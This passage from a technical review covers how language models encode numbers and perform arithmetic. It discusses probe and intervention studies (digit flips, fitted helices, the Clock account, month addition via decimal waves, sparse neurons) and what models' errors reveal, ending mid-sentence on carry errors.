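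Circles suit addition because a model only has to add angles, without any carrying. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, show that multiplication has no comparably simple rule. A model would in effect have to recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back into angles. Their own encoding, BitTokens, represents each number by the 64 binary digits that computers use for decimal fractions, along with those of its reciprocal. They trained small models on several numerical tasks and ordinary text at once, with these shares of exactly correct answers:

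| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Single-digit tokens | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Three-digit tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |

FoNE did worse here even on addition, probably because the numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. When Kreitner and colleagues switched the BitTokens encoding from base 2 to base 10, the average share of leading digits that the model got right in multiplication fell from 99% to 53%.

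## Interventions on the numbers a model reads

Training experiments help explain how readable digits arise, but not whether a finished model uses them. Interventions test this directly.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model might not use what a probe seems to read, either because the probe detects something that only correlates with the property or because later layers never use the property. For example, a probe for a number's size might be detecting its digit count. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could recover and what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens' vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered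 little about the count.

A number's vector can also go unused because the model has already moved its information to another position. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of three-digit addition problems and copied hidden states from one problem into the other. Up to layer 16, replacing the states at every position except the last made the model give the other problem's answer about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, the same replacement had almost no effect, because the last position alone determined the answer. A probe might still decode a number such as 375 from the vector at its own token in layer 25, but changing that vector would not change the sum.

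Almost any large change to a hidden state will disturb the output, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence that the model uses the structure being changed. An intervention is more informative if researchers predict a specific new answer and other changes of similar size do not produce it. Changes in random directions are a weak control, since most directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions probably have little to do with numbers. A stronger control is a change based on a rival description of the number, such as a smooth number line.

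Even a successful edit may not show which quantity the edited feature represents. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden states at the equals sign and attributed 81% of the shapes it tested to related quantities, such as a digit of one of the inputs. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all the tests, which included a test for an effect on the output.

### Flipping one digit

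Levy and Geva tested their digit probes on Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they reversed the part of the hidden state that lay along a probe's two directions, which should turn digit d into d + 5 mod 10 (and 375 into 325, for the tens digit). They chose layer 3 because the probes already worked well there and the model should not yet have copied the number to the end of the prompt. They repeated the edit for each digit of every number from 0 to 999:

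| Digit reversed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

Levy and Geva define an answer as close if it is nearer to the intended number than an answer that is off by one in the reversed digit. Taken literally, this would allow only exact answers when the units digit is reversed, so their count must also include errors of exactly one. The original number never counts as close, because it differs from the intended number by five in the reversed digit.

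Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. An edit along a single direction for size, adapted from Levy and Geva's reading of Zhu and colleagues' method, did so in less than 1% of cases. The digit flip succeeds far more often than either, but both are weak baselines. A small error along a size direction prevents an exact match, and there is no figure for how often the linear edit came close.

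A stricter comparison is an edit that scrambles the chosen digit and leaves the other two alone. If all ten digits were then equally likely, the answer would be exactly right 10% of the time and close 28% of the time. The exact results are barely above 10%, so they mainly show that the edit can affect the chosen digit without disturbing the others. The close results are well above 28%, which is better evidence that the reversal pushes the digit towards the opposite side of a circle.

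Levy and Geva also made the reversed part 19 times as large as the original. They reasoned that if the model holds several representations of a number, enlarging one gives it more weight. They chose 19 by searching for the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Scaling by this much may take the hidden state far outside its normal range, which makes both the successes and the failures harder to interpret.

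Between 85% and 90% of the edits missed the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or may have moved some information before layer 3. The peaks at several periods in the embedding spectra suggest a more specific explanation. Adding 5 to a digit reverses waves of periods 10, 10/3 and 2, but leaves waves of periods 5 and 2.5 unchanged. Levy and Geva reversed only the plane their probe had found. Editing 372 this way would move its units digit to 7 on the circle, but a separate direction for parity could still mark the number as even. The even digits nearest to 7 are 6 and 8, so a model that used both features would often miss by one. Checking whether the near misses keep the original digit's parity would test this.

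The results indicate that these planes influence Llama 3's answer, but the model probably does not rely on them alone. Because adding 0 changes nothing, the task requires only copying and cannot show that the model adds with digit circles. The result also does not carry over to models that tokenize each digit separately. In Mistral 7B, later positions can copy the "3" and the "7" from their own tokens, so an edit at the "5" might fail even if the hidden state there contained a clear circle for every digit.

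### Replacing a number with a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a description of the whole number in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the hidden state at the token for a number a as

helix(a) = C · B(a), with

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

and the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C has one column for each of the nine terms and determines where the line and the circles lie in the hidden state. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight terms contribute.

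They chose the periods partly from a Fourier transform of GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 360 after the first layer, which had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they added 361, because an odd number of rows has no frequency of exactly 1/2. They also included period 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. Values along the main direction of variation jumped at 100, so they limited the inputs to 0–99. All three models have single tokens for these numbers and their sums.

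To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the hidden states to 100 principal components, found the coefficients by linear regression and converted the result back to the full space. They then ran the model on a problem with a different first number and inserted the fitted vector for a. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer for a in GPT-J, at the best layer for each method:

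| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial of degree nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

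For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the actual vector's effect, compared with 73% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. A polynomial of degree nine can turn at most eight times, so it can follow a number's size but not a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Its smaller effect is good evidence that addition depends on the periodic part of the vector.

The helix captures less of what the model uses for other tasks. The principal components did better on three of them. For division by 5, the polynomial did as well as the helix, probably because the quotient depends mostly on the number's size. On the last task, which only requires copying *a*, the helix produced 68% of the full effect.

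Several controls support the result for addition. The helix still did better than the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's hidden states harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector, which suggests that addition depends on them. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles also did better than the alternatives in most comparisons.

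These tests cannot show whether the tens digit has a digit circle or a value circle. A value circle of period 100 captures about 97% of the variation in a tens-digit circle, so inserting either would have nearly the same effect. One check slightly favours a value circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then located the numbers that do end in 3 on it. They found 93 between 89 and 95, whereas on a tens-digit circle it would coincide with 95. However, a little noise could produce the same order, and a direct comparison would need to include a digit-wise fit.

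### The Clock account of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue from these results that the models add by combining angles, much as Nanda and colleagues' small model did, and they call this method the Clock algorithm. In 37 + 25, the two numbers are at 252 and 180 degrees on the circle of period 10. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees after a full turn, the position of 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 90 degrees, which add up to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. All four circles repeat every 100 numbers, so they place 162 at the same points as 62, and only the line separates the two.

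In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the calculation as follows:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

GPT-J relies mostly on relatively few of its components to add a and b. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and 11 of the 20 mainly carried the helices for a and b. The model still solved 80% of the problems when the researchers fixed all but about 1% of the MLP neurons at their average values. The inputs to the remaining neurons varied with a, b and a + b, most often with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing those inputs with fitted waves kept about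 75% of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested why a model might not simply add along a number line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, added positions on it and took the nearest number as the answer. The line explained 99.7% of the variance but was still too imprecise for exact addition. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

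The third step is the least certain. Adding two angles requires something like cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. The neurons might combine the numbers in another way, and Nikankin and colleagues have proposed that models rely on many separate heuristics instead of one algorithm. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 would have a period of 10 under either account.

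The evidence is also weaker outside GPT-J. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting the helix for a + b had less effect, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to Llama's different kind of MLP. They expect models with single-digit tokenizers, such as Gemma 2 9B, to need extra steps to combine the digits. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) found that, for computed answers, the directions closest to Fourier waves recovered 84% of an intervention's effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, which reads numbers digit by digit.

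### Changing a number's apparent size

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli tested whether models use their logarithmic number line to compare quantities. The preregistered test used plain numerals, on which the models were already 97.6% and 99.4% accurate, so the intervention had little room to change their answers. In a later exploratory test, Cacioli used 200 harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight". The test shifted hidden states along the size direction and measured the average change in the probability of an answer, in percentage points. Ten random directions served as the comparison:

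| Model and layer | Average change | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.07 times |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 23 | 0.1 points | 1.22 times |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.85 times |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, layer 22 | 0.1 points | 2.29 times |

Distances between numbers match a logarithmic scale best in the later layers, but the intervention had almost no effect there. (Elsewhere, Cacioli gives 1.1 points for Llama's layer 23, compared with 0.9 for random directions, which is the same ratio.) In the earlier layers, larger shifts had larger effects. Cacioli concludes that the models do not use the clearest geometry to compare quantities.

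The evidence for a contrast between layers is weak. Even the largest effect was under three percentage points, and random directions are easy to beat. The size direction came from Cacioli's probe, which was overfitted to 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The probe was trained on numerals, but the test questions also included number words, and the model may represent their size along a different direction.

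The effect in later layers could also be weak because the intervention came too late. If Cacioli changed only the quantities' own tokens, the model may already have copied their sizes elsewhere by those layers. Cacioli also notes that later layers might read size in a non-linear way or from several directions, and a shift along one line would not reveal either.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a much stronger effect by searching for a direction that changes the model's choice. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They used 128 examples to train a single direction at the last token of the first number, after layer 13, and tested it on 400 new cases.

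In one test, the model had to choose the larger of 12 and 61. Hindupur and colleagues took the vector's component along the learned direction from a run in which the first number was 99, and inserted it at the token for 12. The model then answered 12. Swaps of this kind changed the model's choice in 94% of test cases. The inserted component evidently made the first number count as the larger one, but the model still wrote 12 rather than 99, so the feature that controlled the comparison was separate from the information the model used to write the number.

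The hidden states for the numbers followed a curve, but changing them along one straight direction through it was enough to control the answer. This is compatible with the helix results for addition, because the two tasks need different information. Every pair in the comparison test differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, so rough size was enough to answer correctly. Testing pairs such as 47 and 48 would show whether the model also uses the units digit. With three-digit numbers at least 100 apart, two separately trained directions switched the choice 86% and 80% of the time.

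Qwen 2.5 tokenizes each digit separately, so the model must have combined the digits into a size by the number's last token. An attention head in layer 14 then copies this information to the second number, which makes layer 13 a good place to intervene. Hindupur and colleagues caution that their tests mainly show that the direction is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs it. A search for an effective direction can also find a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

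### Repairing four embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues tried to improve a model's arithmetic by correcting its number vectors. Their sinusoidal probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999 in Llama 3 1B. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted only these four embeddings until they fitted the wave pattern of the others better. They then tested the model on problems that had at least one of the four numbers as an input or as the correct answer:

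| Task | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.6% | 13.0% | 26% |
| Multiplication | 8.5% | 7.7% | 9.4% |

The experiment has an advantage over most edits because random damage to an embedding would be unlikely to make arithmetic more accurate. The improvement suggests that the model benefits when these vectors follow the common pattern. However, most of the errors remained. The error rate for addition was still about five times the model's 2.58% error rate on sums of two numbers below 500, although the two sets of problems are not directly comparable.

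Four tokens are too few to support a general conclusion, and Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale anecdotal. One unusual embedding could account for much of the gain. The sample is also odd because it includes both ends of the range, 0 and 999. Llama 3 1B uses the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so the repair may have helped it write 977 or 999 without improving how it read them. Separate results for numbers as inputs and as answers would distinguish these effects. Moving each embedding towards the average of its neighbours would test whether the gain depends on the waves or whether any adjustment that makes an unusual vector more typical would help.

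## Interventions on the answer a model computes

Changing the vectors for 37 and 25 shows what a model takes from its inputs, but not how it represents their sum, 62. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues looked for periodic features in that representation, using their further-trained GPT-2 XL, which got 99.74% of held-out addition questions right.

### Removing waves from the answer

Each attention and MLP layer contributes to the scores of the possible answers. Zhou and colleagues calculated each layer's contribution to the scores of the numbers 0 to 520 and took its Fourier transform. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 mainly favoured even numbers. Across the test questions, periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in the last 15 layers. The MLPs also contributed low-frequency waves, which favoured all the numbers near the answer. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final scores were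 together enough to identify 108.

To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues replaced each layer's output with the nearest vector that lacked either the slow waves or the fast ones. Fast waves were those with a period of at most 10.4. The table gives the share of correct answers afterwards:

| Filtered outputs | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
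| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP outputs, the model's answer was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right units digit. Without fast waves in the attention outputs, the answer was off by less than 6. This is good evidence that the model needs slow waves for the approximate size of the answer and fast waves for its units digit.

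Zhou and colleagues also conclude that attention mainly performs modular addition while the MLPs mainly estimate size, but the evidence for this division is weaker. Removing the MLPs' fast waves lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on its own, but by about 51 points if attention's fast waves have already been removed. The MLPs must therefore also supply information about the last digit. Filtering an attention layer may also remove information that a later MLP needs to compute the sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark attributed to the MLPs in GPT-J.

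The cut-off also classifies periods 20, 50 and 100 as slow, although waves with these periods can encode the tens digit. An answer that is off by 10 could therefore result from losing the tens digit rather than from a poor estimate of size.

### Adding months with decimal waves

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Months repeat every 12, which is not one of the usual periods in number embeddings. They form a ring in some models' hidden states, as Karkada and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, so a model could instead find the answer by moving halfway around that ring.

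The tests covered questions about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, as well as ordinary addition. For shifts of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of time questions correctly. For shifts of up to 24 months, it was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the shift went past December. If the model were moving around a ring of months, passing December would be no harder than any other step.

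#### Swapping part of a hidden state

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of directions that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. It then replaces only that part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another question. If the matrix R has these directions as its columns, h_o is the original hidden state and h_c comes from the other question, the new state is

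h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

For example, they could take the starting month from "six months after October" and insert it into "two months after April". The model should then answer December, which is two months after October. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested on 512 others. On the months task, eight directions out of 4,096 gave the best results.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect 93.4% of the time, and swapping the shift 97.5%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the whole answer worked 85.2% of the time. (The paper's main text gives somewhat higher figures.) The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Results for the other tasks changed at the same layer, although the two inputs were harder to separate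 in ordinary addition, with success rates of 62–64%.

The search may have found a shortcut, but Feucht and colleagues also swapped answers between tasks, which the search had not trained for. If such a swap worked, inserting the answer part of "6+8=" into a month question would make the model say February. At layer 18, these swaps worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly without intervention. They also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

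In the reverse swap, Feucht and colleagues inserted the answer part of "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model tended to write the hidden sum, 14. Over 60% of these swaps from month questions gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the swaps produced different numbers for them, which would not be possible if the inserted part encoded only a position on a ring of 12 months.

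The model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the swap revealed the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of interventions. Many of the errors therefore came from converting the sum to a month.

One would expect the extra 100 if the swapped part consists mostly of circles whose periods divide 100, because each of these circles places 14 and 114 at the same point. Month questions never require the model to tell the two numbers apart.

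#### Which circles carry the sum

Feucht and colleagues found the ring of months at the month's own token, but a ring for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22–25, after the model had already computed the sum. They looked for rings only among the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a weaker one at layer 18. The different results for 3 and 15 do not depend on that search, and they also support the conclusion that the model does not use the ring of months to add.

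Linear probes trained on ordinary addition found waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in the hidden state for the sum. The signal at longer periods was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods, and Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 partly because they fit base 10. These six periods closely match the decimal system. Whether the tens digit is odd or even repeats every 20 numbers, its remainder mod 5 repeats every 50, and the digit itself repeats every 100. But circles based on the number's whole value, with the same periods, and features based on separate digits would fit these results equally well.

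To test whether the waves affect answers, Feucht and colleagues used the addition probes to steer the model to a new sum n′. For each period T, one probe estimates the sine of the sum's angle as ŝ, and another estimates the cosine as ĉ. The point lies at a distance r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²) from the centre of the circle. The steered hidden state is

h′ = h + (α · r · sin(2πn′/T) − ŝ) · u_sin + (α · r · cos(2πn′/T) − ĉ) · u_cos.

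Here u_sin and u_cos are the probes' directions, scaled so that adding either one raises its probe's output by 1. With α = 1, the point would keep its distance from the centre and move to the angle for n′. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 7, which is at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10. Steering to 6 moves it to 216 degrees, and the model should answer June. Feucht and colleagues made this change for periods 2, 5 and 10 in weekday questions, for those and periods 20 and 50 in month and hour questions, and for all six periods in ordinary addition.

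Averaged over all questions, probability shifted to the intended answers in every task, although the probes were trained only on addition. This is good evidence that the tasks share these features. But Feucht and colleagues used α = 10, which puts each point ten times as far from the centre as normal. Steering also worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but mostly failed with "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues infer that these waves alone do not fully override what the later layers compute. One possible reason is that the edit changes the circles but leaves other signs of the original sum, such as its size.

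#### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. For 28 neurons, a substantial part of this vector lay in the directions that the search had found for the answer to addition problems. Almost all the neurons selected in the same way for the other tasks were among these 28. The table shows accuracy after setting some of the activations in layer 18 to zero:

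| Task | No change | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, shifts of 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays, shifts of 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours, shifts of 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

Switching off these 28 neurons did much more harm than switching off all the others in the layer. They are only part of the mechanism, because the model still got a quarter to a half of the answers right without them, and all the other layers stayed intact.

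The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron of period 10, for example, responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Each group writes to the plane the probes found for its period. The six neurons of period 5 together produce a vector that points at roughly the angle of the sum mod 5. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just these two moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

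Llama's neurons also have a structure suited to adding angles. Each neuron multiplies two values computed from the hidden state. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the time questions, one value came mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the shift. In one neuron with period 5, the first value is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the shift is one more than a multiple of 5.

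Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate products of this kind, which their Clock account requires. The match with that account is incomplete because, in ordinary addition, both values in each of the 28 neurons depended on both numbers.

Weekdays fit the account less well. When Feucht and colleagues swapped weekday answers into addition problems, the model behaved as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best when they treated Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be the same, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at 10 as at 0. That would still not explain why Monday is 5.

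The study covers only one model, and it does not explain how later layers convert 14 to February.

### Digits that depend on their neighbours

Yan edited single digits of the answer in Llama 3 8B by changing the hidden state at the last token from layer 17 on, after the model has gathered the information it needs from earlier tokens. Yan used sums from 200 to 999, each of which the model writes as one token.

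Suppose the answer is 423 and the edit should change its tens digit to 5. Yan computed a direction for 5 from sums with a hundreds digit of 4, by taking the average hidden state for sums with a tens digit of 5 and subtracting the average for sums with other tens digits. The same procedure gave a direction for 2. The edit removed some of the direction for 2 and added some of the direction for 5. It counted as a success only if the model then wrote exactly 453.

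These edits worked when Yan had learned the directions from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions learned from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, especially for large changes to the tens digit. The success of edits to the units digit depended on the tens digit in the same way.

Yan then calculated a rotation that aligned the directions from one context with those from another. The rotated directions worked nearly as well as directions learned in the new context, but directions rotated randomly or with a rotation calculated for the wrong context did not.

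The directions from different tens-digit contexts became less similar in later layers. For the sum of the two units digits, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. After rotation, it was at least 0.99 at every layer from 17 to 28.

This close match also makes the success of the rotated edits less surprising. Yan calculated each rotation from the full set of directions in the new context, including those needed for the edit, so the rotated directions were almost copies of directions already known to work. Calculating the rotation from eight digits and then editing the other two would be a stronger test.

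The failed transfers are still evidence against these layers having one fixed circle per digit. If the tens digit had its own plane, independent of the other digits, changing it from 2 to 5 would require the same edit whether the hundreds digit was 4 or 7.

Value circles are one possible explanation. On a value circle of period 100, going from 423 to 424 moves the point left, near the top of the circle, while going from 473 to 474 moves it right, near the bottom. A units-digit edit learned for a tens digit of 2 would therefore push the wrong way for a tens digit of 7, and rotating it by half a turn would correct it. If the model also had a units-digit circle, whose directions do not depend on the tens digit, edit directions from different contexts would be partly similar, as Yan found.

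The output tokens may also partly explain why the differences between contexts grow in later layers. Llama 3 has a separate output vector for each three-digit answer, so the last layers have to produce one score for "423" as a whole rather than a score for each digit.

Yan did not test whether the digits form a circle. A rotation preserves the distances between points, but it would align ten digits that are all the same distance from each other just as well as ten digits on a circle. Yan's results also don't contradict Levy and Geva's digit probes, because those probes read the numbers in the input, while Yan edited the answer.

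### Correcting wrong answers

If a model uses sinusoidal features for its answers, strengthening those features might correct some of its mistakes. *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* reports such a test for multiplication and division in three models. The researchers trained their strict sinusoidal probe, which gives each feature one wave, to read the correct result from the hidden state at each layer. For every integer y from 0 to 999, they then searched for a vector e_y that the probe would read as y. When a model's answer was wrong, they replaced its hidden state h with the mixture

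αh + (1 − α)e_y,

where y was the correct answer. With the best layer and setting, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors.

The method cannot improve a model's arithmetic in practice, because it has to be given the correct answer. It shows that later layers can sometimes use a vector designed to suit the probe, although more than half of the errors remained in the best case. The researchers chose the best value of α for each layer and operation, which makes the results look better than they would with a value fixed in advance.

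The experiment does not show that the waves caused the corrections. Vectors designed for an earlier sinusoidal probe worked less well in all but four settings, but that probe is also based on waves. Vectors designed for a linear classifier of the same accuracy would be a better comparison. If they corrected as many errors, the gain would come from supplying the answer in a readable form, whether or not that form used waves.

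In a second experiment, the researchers removed layers instead of supplying the answer. They chose layers of Llama 3.2 3B after which the probe often no longer gave the correct result, and removed them one at a time. This improved accuracy in four of six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, and removing any one of the three layers chosen for division reduced errors by 27–64%.

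The division result is hard to interpret because the complete model got only 5.9% of the divisions right. Since it improved this much after a layer was removed, it may already have been able to divide but given its answers in an unexpected form. The researchers also caution that the probe found few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

### Many heuristics or one method

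Nikankin and colleagues (2025) proposed a rival account in which arithmetic comes from a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple property of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists the main types. Some neurons respond when an input or the result lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number or has a certain pattern of digits. For 37 + 25, neurons that promote results from 55 to 70 and neurons that promote results ending in 2 would together select 62.

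Naganna and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, in words or as Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 on by their effect on the answer, then kept those near the top of all three lists. Llama 3 8B kept nearly all of its ability to add and subtract when the researchers replaced the activity of all but these shared neurons in those layers with average values. Replacing the activity of the shared neurons instead quickly damaged the answers, while replacing that of the same number of random neurons had little effect.

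They also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Like the sinusoidal steering, this test supplies the correct answer, because the copied activity comes from a run that produced it. It shows that the shared neurons carry the result, but not how they compute it.

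Periodic features and heuristics overlap. On problems written in symbols, Naganna and colleagues classed 808 of the shared addition neurons in Llama 3 8B as responding to a digit pattern in the result, 596 to its remainder and 387 to its range. A neuron could belong to several classes. A neuron that responds to a remainder is periodic by definition, and the response of one that detects a tens digit of 5 repeats every 100 numbers.

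In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. For every units digit, at least one neuron's contributions separated sums ending in that digit from the others with a score of 0.9 or more, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One neuron distinguished odd from even sums, and another responded to whether the sum was divisible by 5. For remainders mod 3, 7 and 9, no neuron did much better than chance.

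These scores estimate each neuron's influence from gradients, so they are weaker evidence than switching the neurons off. Still, the periods that matter by these scores match those Feucht and colleagues found. The neurons for individual units digits were in layers 19–31, after the layer where Feucht and colleagues located the sum. The model may therefore first represent the sum with waves and then use neurons for particular digits to turn it into scores for the possible answers. But the two studies used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and neither traced the connections from one group of neurons to the other.

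It is harder to establish how the neurons in layer 18 produce the waves. The six neurons of period 5 are too few for a table with one neuron for each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders mod 5. This favours a shared formula, although neurons that Feucht and colleagues left out may also contribute. Switching off the six neurons one at a time would test this further. Removing any one of them should shift the angle for several remainders if the neurons form a wave together, but should mainly affect sums with a single remainder if each neuron handles one remainder of the sum.

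## Whether models' errors match what the probes read

A model's ordinary mistakes offer another test of how it represents numbers. If it represents each digit separately, noise should sometimes corrupt one digit without changing the others. If it represents the number as one noisy quantity, wrong answers should cluster around the right value. Levy and Geva give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where answers such as 823 and 633 would suggest separate digits, while 831 and 834 would suggest a single quantity.

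The waves in number embeddings suggest a third pattern of errors. A model that combined an exact units digit with a rough estimate of the number's size would be off by multiples of 10, even if it didn't represent the tens or hundreds digit separately. Zhou and colleagues produced such errors in GPT-2 XL by removing the slow waves from its MLP outputs.

### Sums of several numbers

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o rarely fails on such short sums, but when it added 15 numbers, most of its errors were also multiples of 10.

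The 80% figure is weak evidence by itself that models represent digits separately, because a single noisy quantity could produce about as many one-digit errors. An answer that is off by one differs from the right answer in only one digit nine times out of ten, and an answer that is off by three does so seven times out of ten. The errors that are multiples of 10 and 100 are better evidence, because they rule out simple noise around the right value. They are consistent with separate digits, but errors of 10 are also consistent with a model that represents the units digit exactly and the number's overall size approximately.

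Writing the answer one digit at a time cannot explain the pattern in Llama 3, which writes each of these totals as a single token, but it may matter in other models. Gemma 2 2B writes the hundreds digit first. Sun and colleagues collected 3,329 of its wrong answers to sums of two three-digit numbers. All but one had the wrong hundreds digit, 66% had the wrong tens digit and 16% had the wrong units digit, so at least 66% of the errors involved two or more digits. Some of these answers may still be close to the correct total. If the correct total is 398 and the model starts with 4 and continues with 08, it gets two digits wrong but misses by only 10.

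#### Faulty carrying

A model that adds column by column and gets a carry wrong would also miss by 10 or 100, even if it read every digit correctly. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *The Shape of Addition*, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before writing the digits to the right.

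In the sum 275 + 168 + 254 = 697, the units column adds up to 17 and the tens column to 18. The amount flowing into the hundreds column is 18/10 + 17/100 = 1.97, which Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. Rounding it down gives the correct carry of 1. A model that estimated 2.01 instead would carry 2 and write 797. A small error in a continuous quantity would then change the hundreds digit by one and the answer by exactly 100.

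If the estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, the chance of an error is

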